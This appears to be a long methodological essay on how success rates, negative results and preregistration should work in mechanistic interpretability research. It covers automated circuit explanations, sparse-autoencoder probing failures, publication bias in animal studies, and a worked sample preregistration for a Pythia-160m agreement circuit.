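The label given to a single component can imply how often it behaves that way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head because it supposedly attends to the preceding word. In 150 samples of general text, the preceding word received the most attention in only 42% of cases (34 to 50%). The label may fit the prompts the earlier researchers used, but it poorly describes what the head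 usually does.

### The cost in labour

An experienced person needs about two hours to read one attribution graph, according to a figure that Birardi and Paulo cite. The number of prompts needed for a margin of error w is roughly:

n = z² × p(1 − p)/w²

If the success rate is near 25%, estimating it with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 72 prompts, or 144 hours of reading. A margin of 5 points takes 288 prompts and 576 hours, more than 14 working weeks. A second rater doubles the hours. Exclusions also require collecting more cases. At the overall rate in the study by Tan and colleagues, a group would need about 236 failures to get 50 usable ones.

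Most groups that can publish a set of case studies could also estimate roughly how often their method works. One person could analyze fifty random prompts in two and a half weeks, which would be enough to distinguish a method that works on a quarter of prompts from one that works on half. It would be hard to measure precise rates by hand for many types of prompt or for several models.

Anthropic does not seem to have updated its estimate of one in four since March 2025. Several newer success rates come from attempts to automate circuit reading, which would remove most of the effort.

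### Automated descriptions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates every step from a model's neurons to a written account. Its program groups neurons that depend on the same input words and favour the same outputs. A language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts from each description alone how strongly the group depends on each word, or how much it favours each possible answer. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

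Arora and colleagues tested automatic descriptions on questions about state capitals. Across eight groups of neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.77 for input words, about the same as the 0.78 for human descriptions. For outputs, they averaged 0.81, against 0.65 for human descriptions. But the program generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, so the winner's curse may have inflated its results. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand, and they picked the task because it was already well understood. The scores therefore don't show how often the program would succeed on a random prompt. A high score means only that the description matches the attribution numbers. Researchers have to intervene on the group to show that it works as described.

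Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups did undergo such a test. In the 49 swaps that aimed for "Austin", target groups labelled by people worked 38 times and those labelled by the program worked 40 times. This comparison covers only one target because only the Dallas graph had human labels.

Another way to check an automated reader is to give it circuits whose workings are known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. An AI agent proposed a role for each of the 163 components and tested the proposal with interventions. Depending on the language model behind it, the agent chose the right type of role for 67 to 79% of the components and correctly described the overall task for 25 to 83%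 of the circuits. Always guessing the most common type of role would have been right for 44% of the components. The agent's detailed descriptions were weaker, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are proper prevalence figures, with a full list of cases and an answer key, but the cases are all artificial networks. The only naturally trained model was Llama-3-8B, in which the best agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components of an arithmetic circuit. A confidence interval for 8 out of 10 would be 49 to 94%, and even that would be misleading because all ten components belong to one circuit.

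Explanations of natural circuits can only be checked against what people have published about them. Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, and the agent at first looked competitive. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads of the indirect object circuit and their roles from memory, without running an experiment. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of having memorized the answer. To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that the remaining real results were enough to identify the pattern.

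Some disagreements with the published explanations arose because those explanations were incomplete or ambiguous, as with the previous-token head. The agent's results also varied substantially from run to run, so a group that ran it several times and kept only the best explanation would inflate the success rate again.

Researchers could still use an automated judge to estimate prevalence if people checked a random part of its work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated judge accepts the explanations for 200 of 500 random prompts. People then check 50 of the accepted explanations and 50 of the rejected ones, both chosen at random. They confirm 40 of the accepted explanations (80%) and find that 5 of the rejected ones (10%) were good after all. The corrected success rate is:

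0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

The margin of error is about 7.3 percentage points, mostly because of the small human samples. Reading 100 random prompts without the automated judge would give a margin of about 9.5 points for the same human effort. Khan and colleagues did a smaller check of this kind, in which two people rated 68 component descriptions. The automated judges' scores agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.83 between the two people. But those ratings used a known correct answer for comparison. Agreement would probably be lower for a graph from an ordinary prompt, where the model's actual computation is unknown.

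## What publishing negative results would require

A success rate of one in four counts the failed analyses without describing them. A researcher who wants to avoid repeating a failure, or to learn what a method can't do, needs those descriptions. But many of the failures would not be worth a paper. If someone traces a behaviour and can't make sense of the graph, the model may have no compact mechanism for it, the method may be unable to find the mechanism, or the analyst may have made a mistake.

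### Informative negative results

A negative result says something about the network, and not just about the analyst, if it meets three conditions:

- The method could have detected the effect, given the number of prompts and the noise in the measurements.
- A positive control worked, meaning that the same procedure found an effect in a case where researchers already knew there was one.
- The confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

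The hypothetical stroke experiment with ten rats per group fails the third condition because its interval includes both a large benefit and no benefit.

The third condition determines how much data a study needs. Suppose researchers compare two classifiers on n datasets and want to rule out an improvement of Δ or more. The difference between the classifiers varies across datasets with standard deviation σ. If the true average difference is zero, they have an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that lies entirely below Δ when:

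n ≥ (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

If σ is 3 percentage points and Δ is 1 point, they need 71 datasets. With ten, they could expect to rule out only improvements of about 2.7 points or more.

In circuit research, networks with a program built into their weights can serve as positive controls. If a search finds all of 20 planted mechanisms, its detection rate is probably at least 86% (the one-sided 95% limit). The auditor in the earlier example, who started at 50%, could then lower the probability of a dangerous mechanism to about 12%, instead of 43%, after finding nothing. The 12% figure depends on natural mechanisms being as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful.

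*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments that found no effect, and ambiguous cases that could be either. Most abandoned circuit analyses are probably ambiguous, because the analyst stopped before running a control.

### Why animal researchers leave results unpublished

*Publication Bias in Laboratory Animal Research* (ter Riet, Korevaar and colleagues, 2012) surveyed animal researchers in the Netherlands about reasons for not writing up a failure. On a scale from 1 (totally unimportant) to 5 (very important), technical problems and a lack of statistically significant differences each received a median rating of 4. The median was 3 for regarding a study as only a pilot, 2.5 for loss of interest and 2 for lack of time. Respondents thought supervisors, editors and reviewers were more responsible for non-publication than junior researchers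 were.

The 454 respondents typically estimated that 50% of approved animal experiments are published, with the middle half of the answers between 32% and 70%. But those who had co-authored more than five papers estimated 80% for their own experiments. The 21 respondents from companies estimated only 10%, both overall and for their own work.

These are opinions, and the gap between 50 and 80% gives reason to distrust them. People may remember their own record as better than it was. The survey's introduction also mentioned a 50% publication rate, so respondents may have anchored on that number, in which case ter Riet and colleagues think 80% could be closer to the truth. Only about 14 to 24% of the researchers who received the invitation replied, and they may care more about the problem than the rest. The project records from Utrecht, with 60% published in some form, are better evidence of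 the rate, but they can't show what researchers were thinking.

If the ratings are roughly right, making failures quicker to write up won't be enough. Supervisors and reviewers would also have to want them.

### How a model stores facts

Interpretability researchers have published some failures. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They narrowed the lookup to five early feed-forward layers, which on their own could identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. They then spent months trying to explain what the neurons in those layers compute, and mostly failed.

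This work included an informative negative result. The team had considered a two-stage mechanism in which the first layers turn each name into an arbitrary code and later layers look up the code. An arbitrary code contains no information about sport, so a probe trained on the first stage should do no better than guessing on new names. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through those layers, which rules out a clean separation into two stages. The probe also passed a positive control, because it could clearly identify the sport after the last of the five layers.

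The reason for the broader failure is unclear. The team suspected that there may be little to find, since memorising unrelated facts offers no general rule for a network to exploit, but did not claim to have shown this. They largely gave up after six or seven person-months and recommended treating the lookup as a black box, so that researchers could concentrate on how a model represents the facts and uses them later.

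### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The best-documented negative results concern features found by sparse autoencoders. Researchers can test whether these features are useful by applying them to a task that matters to people outside interpretability and comparing them with a simpler method.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as the task. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and used Gemma-2-9B as the main model. They built their probes from the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two labels. They expected these probes to do well when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn a false pattern than one using thousands of raw activations.

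The baseline was a set of five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated this with the feature-based probes added to the set. This avoids the winner's curse, which would have favoured the features if the researchers had tried many autoencoders and kept the one with the best test score.

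With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any of the 20 training-set sizes or 19 degrees of imbalance tested. Logistic regression, the simpler method, also did better in direct comparisons on mislabelled data and on texts that differed from the training data.

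The SAE probing experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions. It used many datasets, and its plots include 95% confidence intervals. It had no formal positive control, but it could show an apparent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results for the autoencoders kept appearing and then vanished when they looked harder for a strong baseline, so a group that stopped at the first comparison would have had a positive paper. The team had published more favourable results a few months earlier, and in the same post they call the new ones "substantially more negative".

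Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower test in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on requests from other sources, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They measured the probability that a probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, scored 1.0 on validation data and 0.999 on the new requests. A probe using a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests.

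The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. These scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on new ones, so the autoencoder had evidently lost some of the relevant information. Retraining it on conversations reduced the gap on new requests only to 0.039.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a fault in the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones suspiciously well, and the researchers discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also expose such faults.

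### What the failures changed

Smith and colleagues moved from basic research on sparse autoencoders to other topics, including comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept autoencoders as a tool and did not call them useless. They also doubted that related methods such as transcoders, the basis of Anthropic's attribution graphs, would soon transform the field.

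Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of their post that the test is weak evidence about the autoencoders themselves. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than one that uses everything. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, but had a language model choose the features. On two of three tasks, using only the feature it rated most relevant improved the score on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052 over a probe with eight features.

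The objection adds a fourth condition, that the claim being tested must predict the effect. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They list several possible reasons for their result, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, and say they are now less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform best. A member of the team replied to Marks that they changed course because of several failed applications and known defects, taken together.

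*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features, a control that tests on real models lack. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

Interpretability researchers have published some failures, and a major conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. But there are few such reports. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. The studies of stored facts, harmful intent and the 113 datasets also came from overlapping groups of researchers, so they do not show that publishing failures is common.

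### Special tracks and continuous review

These failures may also have been unusually easy to publish. In *Position* (2024), Karl, Kemeter and colleagues think results showing that an established method does worse than expected are published more often than results showing that a new method fails to beat existing ones. Sparse autoencoders were popular, so evidence against them was more newsworthy than a failed attempt to find a circuit for some minor behaviour.

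Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning should publish more negative results. They propose eight measures, including special conference tracks, funding for replications and new guidance for reviewers. They also want authors to describe what failed on the way to a successful method. A 2022 competition on counting animals in camera-trap image sequences encouraged this. Karl and colleagues point out that winners can be candid because their paper is already guaranteed a place.

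However, their definition of a negative result is too broad for this purpose. It covers any study that fails to show a new method predicts significantly better than existing ones, so a comparison on three small datasets would qualify. They ask for sound experiments and an analysis of why the method failed, which would exclude many weak studies, but they don't require a confidence interval that rules out a useful improvement.

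Lan and colleagues want a permanent website for interpretability where researchers can post replications, partial results and critiques at any time, comment on a single plot, and continue work that others have abandoned. Contributors would build a public portfolio so that this work could count towards their careers. Much of this work already exists but is hard to find. For example, someone retested the indirect object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original effect, but reported this in a comment on a forum post.

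The website is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues say it depends on active users, whom they have not yet gathered. They plan to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. They also mention two related efforts, though neither is a system for reviewing the whole field. ARBOR is an open project in which researchers post questions about reasoning models and share partial results, and Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.

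### Reviewers' time, weak results and unfinished projects

Reviewers are already overloaded. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. If one attribution graph in four succeeds and every failure became a paper, reviewers would have three failures to review for each success. Informative negative results deserve full review, but most failed attempts need a format that takes much less work to review.

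Many weak negative results could also mislead readers. Suppose ten groups look for a mechanism with a method that detects a quarter of such mechanisms, and none finds it. If their chances of missing it were independent, a reader who started at 50% could lower the probability that it exists to about 5%. But if the method consistently fails in some cases, such as on long prompts, all ten groups will miss the mechanism for the same reason, and the probability may still be close to 43%.

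*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that language models now make it easy to search through large numbers of failures, but warns that publishing many of them without curation could be worse than publishing none. It does not test whether such records would help. Lan and colleagues would let users filter posts by votes or show only those from verified experts. Filters would save time, but if users vote for the most interesting failures, readers who filter by votes will again see a selected sample.

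Karl and colleagues answer most objections of this kind by saying that they apply equally to positive results. For example, the choice of settings can produce a false success as well as a false failure. This answer is only partly convincing, because a programming error is usually more likely to hide a real mechanism than to create convincing evidence of a false one, so failures need positive controls even more than successes do.

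Abandoned projects are harder to deal with, because researchers often drift away from them without deciding that they have failed. Suppose a group starts 40 analyses. Ten succeed, 18 reach an eight-hour limit without success, and the group drops the other 12 before the limit. The success rate is 25% if the dropped analyses count as failures, 36% if they are excluded, and 55% if all 12 would have succeeded with more time. Readers can calculate this range only if the group records when and why it stopped each analysis.

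### An attempts log

A minimal alternative to publishing each failure is an attempts log, a list of everything a group tried, attached to the positive paper that came out of the work. An attempt could begin when someone first runs an analysis on a new behaviour or prompt, and end with a result, a time limit or a stated reason for stopping. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
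|---|---|
| Start | Attempt 17, 3 March |
| Case and reason for choosing it | Plural of an unusual noun, suggested by a colleague |
| Model and method | GPT-2 small, automated search, mean ablation |
| Versions tried | 4 thresholds, 2 sets of prompts |
| Positive control | Same settings recovered a known circuit |
| Outcome | No circuit below the size limit was faithful enough |
| Effort and reason for stopping | 5 hours, moved to another task |
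| Files | Link to prompts, scores and code |

At five minutes per entry, 40 attempts would take a little over three hours to record. Software could fill in some of the fields. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that stores each circuit search in a standard record, with the task, the model, the search algorithm and its settings, and the score of every component. The library lets users run any of 13 search algorithms in a few lines of code, which also makes it easier to try many analyses and report the best one.

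Automatic records don't show why someone chose a task or gave up on it, and a single attempt can produce hundreds of runs, so a person would still have to group the runs and explain the outcome. The log should also separate failures that had no control from informative negative results.

Reviewers could check that a log exists without judging every entry. They should not reward authors for listing more failures, since Karl and colleagues warn that this could lead people to invent some. Authors might also leave out embarrassing attempts or write the log from memory at the end. Dated files would make this harder, though not impossible.

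A log attached to a positive paper could still recover much of what is missing. Most of the unreported animals in Utrecht came from projects that had published something, and circuit research may be similar. But a group that gets no positive result from a year's work has no paper to attach its log to. It could post the log by itself, but if it didn't, outsiders would know that results were missing only if the group had announced the project at the start.

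## What preregistration would require

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, planned analysis and decision rules before they know the results. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also judge the question and methods before the results exist, and if they approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Held-out testing needs no announcement, because researchers set some data aside while they explore and use it only to check the finished claim.

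### Luck, choice of analysis and unpublished results

Held-out testing removes score inflation due to luck, such as when a group picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good circuits, but not the advantage of an ablation or metric picked for its high score. Reusing held-out data also weakens its protection against luck. If a group checks 20 versions of a circuit on the same held-out prompts and reports the best, luck inflates the reported score again.

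Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the analysis by its result, if they haven't already tried the alternatives. In animal research it usually includes a held-out test, since the registered experiment uses animals that nobody has measured yet. In circuit research, the network and often the prompts already exist, so the plan has to call for new ones.

A researcher can still preregister a study, get a disappointing result and publish nothing. The public record then shows that a result is missing, but not what it was. Registered reports address this problem because the journal accepts the paper before the results are known.

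### Registering animal studies

Researchers can record plans for animal studies in two public registries, preclinicaltrials.eu and the German Animal Study Registry. If every study had to be registered, anyone could calculate the publication rate, which the Utrecht researchers needed committee records to find. But as Ellis describes, researchers were still debating in 2022 whether animal studies should be preregistered like clinical trials. A voluntary registry gives a publication rate only for the studies people choose to register, and those people may be the least likely to hide a result.

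Clinical trials suggest how much compulsory registration could change. Among trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 57% of those published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 8% reported one. Other changes in medicine between the two periods could have contributed, but the new rule had the strongest association with the decline.

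Ellis argues that preclinical neuroscience needs registered reports because preregistration alone gives researchers too little reason to take part. Someone who preregisters an experiment and finds no effect still has a paper that is hard to publish. A registered report removes that risk and much of the temptation to search the data for something significant.

The format lets authors add unregistered analyses in a separate results section and depart from the plan if they say so. Ellis objects only to departures that make false positives more likely, such as stopping an experiment once the result is significant, or that present a hypothesis found in the data as a prediction. There is also some evidence that registration doesn't make research dull. When 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers from psychology and neuroscience, they judged the registered reports much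 more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

Ellis does not recommend registered reports for purely exploratory studies or for developing methods. Much of circuit research is one or the other.

### Positive results in psychology

Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at whether psychology papers confirmed the first hypothesis they tested. In registered reports, 44% of the results were positive, compared with 96% in ordinary papers, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

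Registration may not explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points, because the two groups of papers differ in other ways too. Registered reports combine a fixed plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Authors also choose the format themselves, and may choose it for hypotheses they doubt, since a negative result won't prevent publication. Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers by topic, and they found the ordinary ones by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis".

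Van den Akker and colleagues tried to isolate preregistration by leaving out registered reports. They paired each of 193 preregistered studies with an ordinary study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The gap disappeared. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz, which included both kinds of registered study, lies in between:

| Comparison | Registered studies | Ordinary papers | Results counted | Positive, registered | Positive, ordinary |
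|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 152, found by search phrase | First hypothesis tested | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 900, random within subfields | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered only | 193, matched | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |

This pattern would fit if guaranteed publication accounted for most of the drop in positive results, but the differences in counting make it hard to be sure. The ordinary papers in the matched comparison had far fewer positive results than those in the other two, probably because van den Akker and colleagues also counted results that were not central to the paper. For the preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. This difference could have hidden an effect of preregistration. Their estimate is also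 imprecise. Its 99% interval for the preregistered studies' positive rate, converted to percentages, runs from about 55% to 79%.

The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in the others. Researchers had calculated statistical power for 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. Van den Akker and colleagues warn that researchers who preregister may be more conscientious, so even these differences might not be due to preregistration.

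### Registered tests of automated explanations

Interpretability researchers have begun to preregister. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) lists registered decision rules, their outcomes and the analyses added later. The study concerns automated explanations of features, in which one language model writes a short description of what activates a feature. Another model, the scorer, reads the description and some snippets of text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit.

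Chen suspected that a scorer could do well on such tests without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores 17-token snippets cut around the point where the feature was most active, so in 91.3% of the snippets that activate the feature, the peak is on the ninth token, which is usually marked. In the other snippets, a fixed random procedure places the marks, and they almost never fall on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked should therefore be nearly always right.

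Chen first tried the rule on 50 features, then registered a test on 500 more. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on snippets that activate the feature and the accuracy on snippets that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.985 on the first 50 features and 0.979 on the new ones. The language models that Neuronpedia had used as scorers reached 0.838 on the new features.

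For comparison, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random positions, which removes the clue. Several of the registered tests use Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, to predict how active a feature is on each token:

| Question | Rule set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ninth-token rule work on 500 more GPT-2 features? | Balanced accuracy above 0.6 | 0.979 | Yes |
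| Does marking position give the answer away for 12 Gemma features, which have longer snippets? | Balanced accuracy above 0.6 | 0.552 | No |
| Does the clue change how features rank? | Jev's scores on the snippets track the clue more closely than its scores on ordinary text | Correlations of 0.51 and 0.73 | Not shown |
| Does the clue change which explanation scores best? | At least 25% disagreement between the two kinds of text, beyond the disagreement within each | 27%, against 25% and 31% within each | Not shown |
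| Does a small model trained on the snippets use a shortcut? | Keeps half its score with a blank explanation and loses half on ordinary text | Kept 12%, lost 63% | Not shown |
| Does an open 8-billion-parameter model use the explanation? | Beats its own score with shuffled explanations | 0.194 against 0.019 | Yes |
| Does Jev predict neuron activity better than GPT-4 did? | Higher score on significantly more than half of 400 neurons | 256 of 400 | Yes |

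The three "not shown" verdicts make the study more informative than its main result alone. Without them, readers might conclude that the flawed snippets had put Neuronpedia's features in the wrong order, but Chen found no evidence of that. The ranking test could have missed a moderate effect, though. When Chen later tried the test's rule on artificial rankings, the rule began to detect the clue's influence only at a clue weight of 60%, and did so reliably from 70%.

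The test of the small trained model shows that even a criterion fixed in advance can turn out to be flawed. The model had never seen a blank explanation in training, so its low score without an explanation could reflect an unfamiliar input. A copy trained with no explanations reached 83% of the full model's score, which does suggest a shortcut. Chen reports this result alongside the registered verdict. An author with no registered rule could have reported only the 83%.

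The list of unregistered analyses is also useful. It includes the finding that Jev scored higher on the snippets than on ordinary text for 44 of 49 features. This suggests inflation, although the two sets also differ in length and in the share of passages that don't activate the feature. Another late check weakens the headline figure. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. When the marks on non-activating snippets were placed at random, the ninth-token rule's score fell to 0.880, and the rule beat the stored scorers in only 523 of 1,001 runs. However, a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

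The planned settings for the open model failed on 21 of 100 text sequences in a trial run, so Chen changed the plan before the full run. One registered analysis, a test of a current large language model, never took place.

Chen plans to release the registration file when the paper is published, so outsiders can't yet check the rules or their dates. Mahale tagged the plan for the grid of circuit analyses in a public repository before running it, and reported that one prediction failed, that the discovered circuits and random ones would be equally stable.

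### A sample preregistration for a circuit

Chen's study tests explanations of single features. To preregister a circuit, researchers also have to state what each part does and what should happen when they interfere with it.

Imagine a group that has studied how Pythia-160m chooses between "is" and "are". After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are", to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. While exploring 300 such sentences, the group found six attention heads that seem to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the last word before the verb. It could register a test like this:

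| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The six listed heads carry the number of the subject, and not of the second noun, to the last word |
| Model | Pythia-160m, final checkpoint, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Already seen | All four interventions below, on the 300 exploratory sentences |
| Prompts | 500 new sentences of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun]", half with singular subjects, where the nouns differ in number. No noun repeats or comes from the exploratory set. Lottery numbers drawn after registration seed the random selection |
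| Ablation | Replace a head's output at the last word with its average over the 500 sentences, and leave the feed-forward layers alone |
| Metric | Logit of the correct verb minus logit of the other, averaged over all sentences, including those the model gets wrong |
| Precondition | The intact model prefers the correct verb in at least 70% of sentences. If it doesn't, the group reports this and stops |
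| Null model | The same network with six other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, in place of the claimed ones, repeated 199 times. At most nine of these sets may reduce the metric as much as the claimed heads do |
| Deviations | Log every change with its date and whether the group had seen the affected result. After a result is known, a new analysis can appear beside the registered one but can't replace it |

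The null model uses the trained network because a random one would be too easy to beat. A network with random weights can't choose the right verb, so ablating its heads can't remove that ability. Allowing nine of the 199 random sets to match the claimed heads corresponds to a p-value of 10/200, or 0.05.

The group then commits to a prediction for each intervention:

| Intervention | Expected result | Threshold |
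|---|---|---|
| Ablate every head except the six | 85% of the metric remains | At least 70% |
| Ablate only the six | The metric falls by 65% | At least 50% |
| Give the six their outputs from "The key to the cabinet" | The preferred verb changes in 75% of sentences | At least 50% |
| Give the six their outputs from "The keys to the cabinets" | The preferred verb changes in 5% of sentences | At most 20% |

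The examples in the last two rows are for the sentence about keys, and the group would change the nouns in the other sentences in the same way. A prediction succeeds if its whole 95% interval is on the right side of the threshold, fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and is undecided otherwise. The claim requires all four predictions and the comparison with the null model to succeed, so the group does not need to correct for running several tests. With 500 sentences, the margin of error for a share near 50% is 4.4 percentage points. If the true share in the third row were 60%, the prediction would succeed about 99% of the time.

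Now suppose the results are 84%, 66%, 73% and 38%. The first three predictions succeed, but the fourth result has an interval of 34 to 42%, well above its limit of 20%, which refutes the claim. The six heads clearly matter for choosing the verb, but what they pass on also depends on the second noun, so some other part of the network may help to decide which noun counts. The group can publish that idea as a new hypothesis and test it on more sentences.

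The fourth prediction is the most valuable because the other three could hold whether the heads carry the number of one noun or of both. Most early tests in the dispute about small networks that combine rearrangements had this weakness. A preregistration has little value, however early it is filed, if any plausible mechanism would pass all of its tests.

### Exploration comes first

The most common objection to preregistration is that nobody can specify a discovery in advance. Wang and colleagues could hardly have predicted seven groups of attention heads, some of which act as backups for others. Lindsey and colleagues, who did not preregister, would have predicted that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises its rhymes. Registering that prediction would have left a record that they were wrong, but it would not have helped them find the features for planned words.

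Researchers can instead explore freely and register only the confirmation. According to Ellis, the editorial board of the *Journal of Neuroscience* recommends a similar division for neuroscience experiments, with a first, exploratory stage that looks for an effect and a second, larger stage that estimates its size precisely. In animal research, the second stage requires more animals and perhaps months of work. For the six heads, it requires 500 sentences, and writing down the predictions takes most of the time.

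Chen took much the same approach when comparing Jev with GPT-4. In a pilot with 40 neurons, Jev's average score was 0.025 higher, which could easily have been chance. Chen then settled on the main test and extended the sample to 400 neurons. Jev's advantage held when Chen left out the pilot neurons, and it scored higher on 232 of the remaining 360. Chen had also prepared for a less favourable outcome, which occurred in one secondary test. That test used a coarser rating scale and a measure based only on rank order, and GPT-4 did slightly better.

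Some research may never reach the confirmation stage and can still be worth publishing. Olah and Jermyn's argument for qualitative work applies to it, as long as the authors call it exploratory.

### Looking first and registering afterwards

An animal experiment takes weeks and needs a committee's approval, so it is hard to run one secretly, see the result and then register the plan. A circuit experiment may take minutes, which makes this easier. A dated file proves that the plan existed on that day, but not that the researchers hadn't already run the test.

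Fresh prompts only partly solve the problem. Two sets of 500 sentences from the same template will usually give results within about six percentage points of each other. Someone who has privately run the test on one set can therefore roughly predict the result on the other, and register thresholds that the circuit is bound to pass. The claim may still be true of those sentences, but readers can't tell whether the authors chose the ablation and metric in advance or picked them for their results.

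Testing the claim on a network that did not exist when the authors registered the plan gives better protection. They could train another copy of the model from a new random seed, or name a forthcoming model whose weights only its developer has. The plan would need a rule for finding the relevant heads, because different heads may do the same job in another network. Using a new network also tests a broader claim, so the original claim about Pythia-160m could still be correct if the mechanism is missing from the new network.

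Data that is new to the researchers can also have been part of a model's training data. The neuron data on which Jev beat GPT-4 had been public since 2023, and Jev's developer has not disclosed what Jev was trained on, so Chen couldn't rule out that it included this data. The feature activity on ordinary text did not have this problem, because Chen calculated it for the study.

A third party can reduce the problem further. The authors could hand over their code and a description of the prompts, and the third party could write the sentences, run the test and publish the result. The authors could also register ten defensible combinations of ablation and metric, and let the third party pick one at random or run them all. They would then gain little from knowing privately which combination gives the best score. For a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company would have to give the third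 party access.

Reviewers of a registered report provide some of the same protection if they change the plan, since the authors may have seen results only for the original version. But waiting weeks for reviews is a long delay for an experiment that takes minutes, so this format makes most sense for claims that are disputed or take a lot of resources to test. Ordinary preregistration may not slow publication. In van den Akker and colleagues' comparison, preregistered studies spent an average of 258 days in review and the others 269, although the comparison covers only published studies.

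### Registered tests of easy tasks

Registering a study doesn't make its task representative. Choosing between "is" and "are" is easy to study because there are only two possible answers and a simple rule determines which is right. If all the registered predictions had succeeded, the group would have had good evidence for an existence claim about one network, but no evidence about how the same network writes a story or answers a medical question.

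Preregistering only the confirmation stage also doesn't remove the selection that happens during exploration, because groups have no reason to register tests of circuits that looked hopeless at that stage.

To support a prevalence claim, researchers have to register their plan before they choose their cases. The group that drew 60 questions from a file of 4,000 could have registered the file, the number of questions, how it would draw them, the time limit for each analysis and the definition of success. It could still have explored each question without predicting a mechanism in advance, but it would have had to report all 60.
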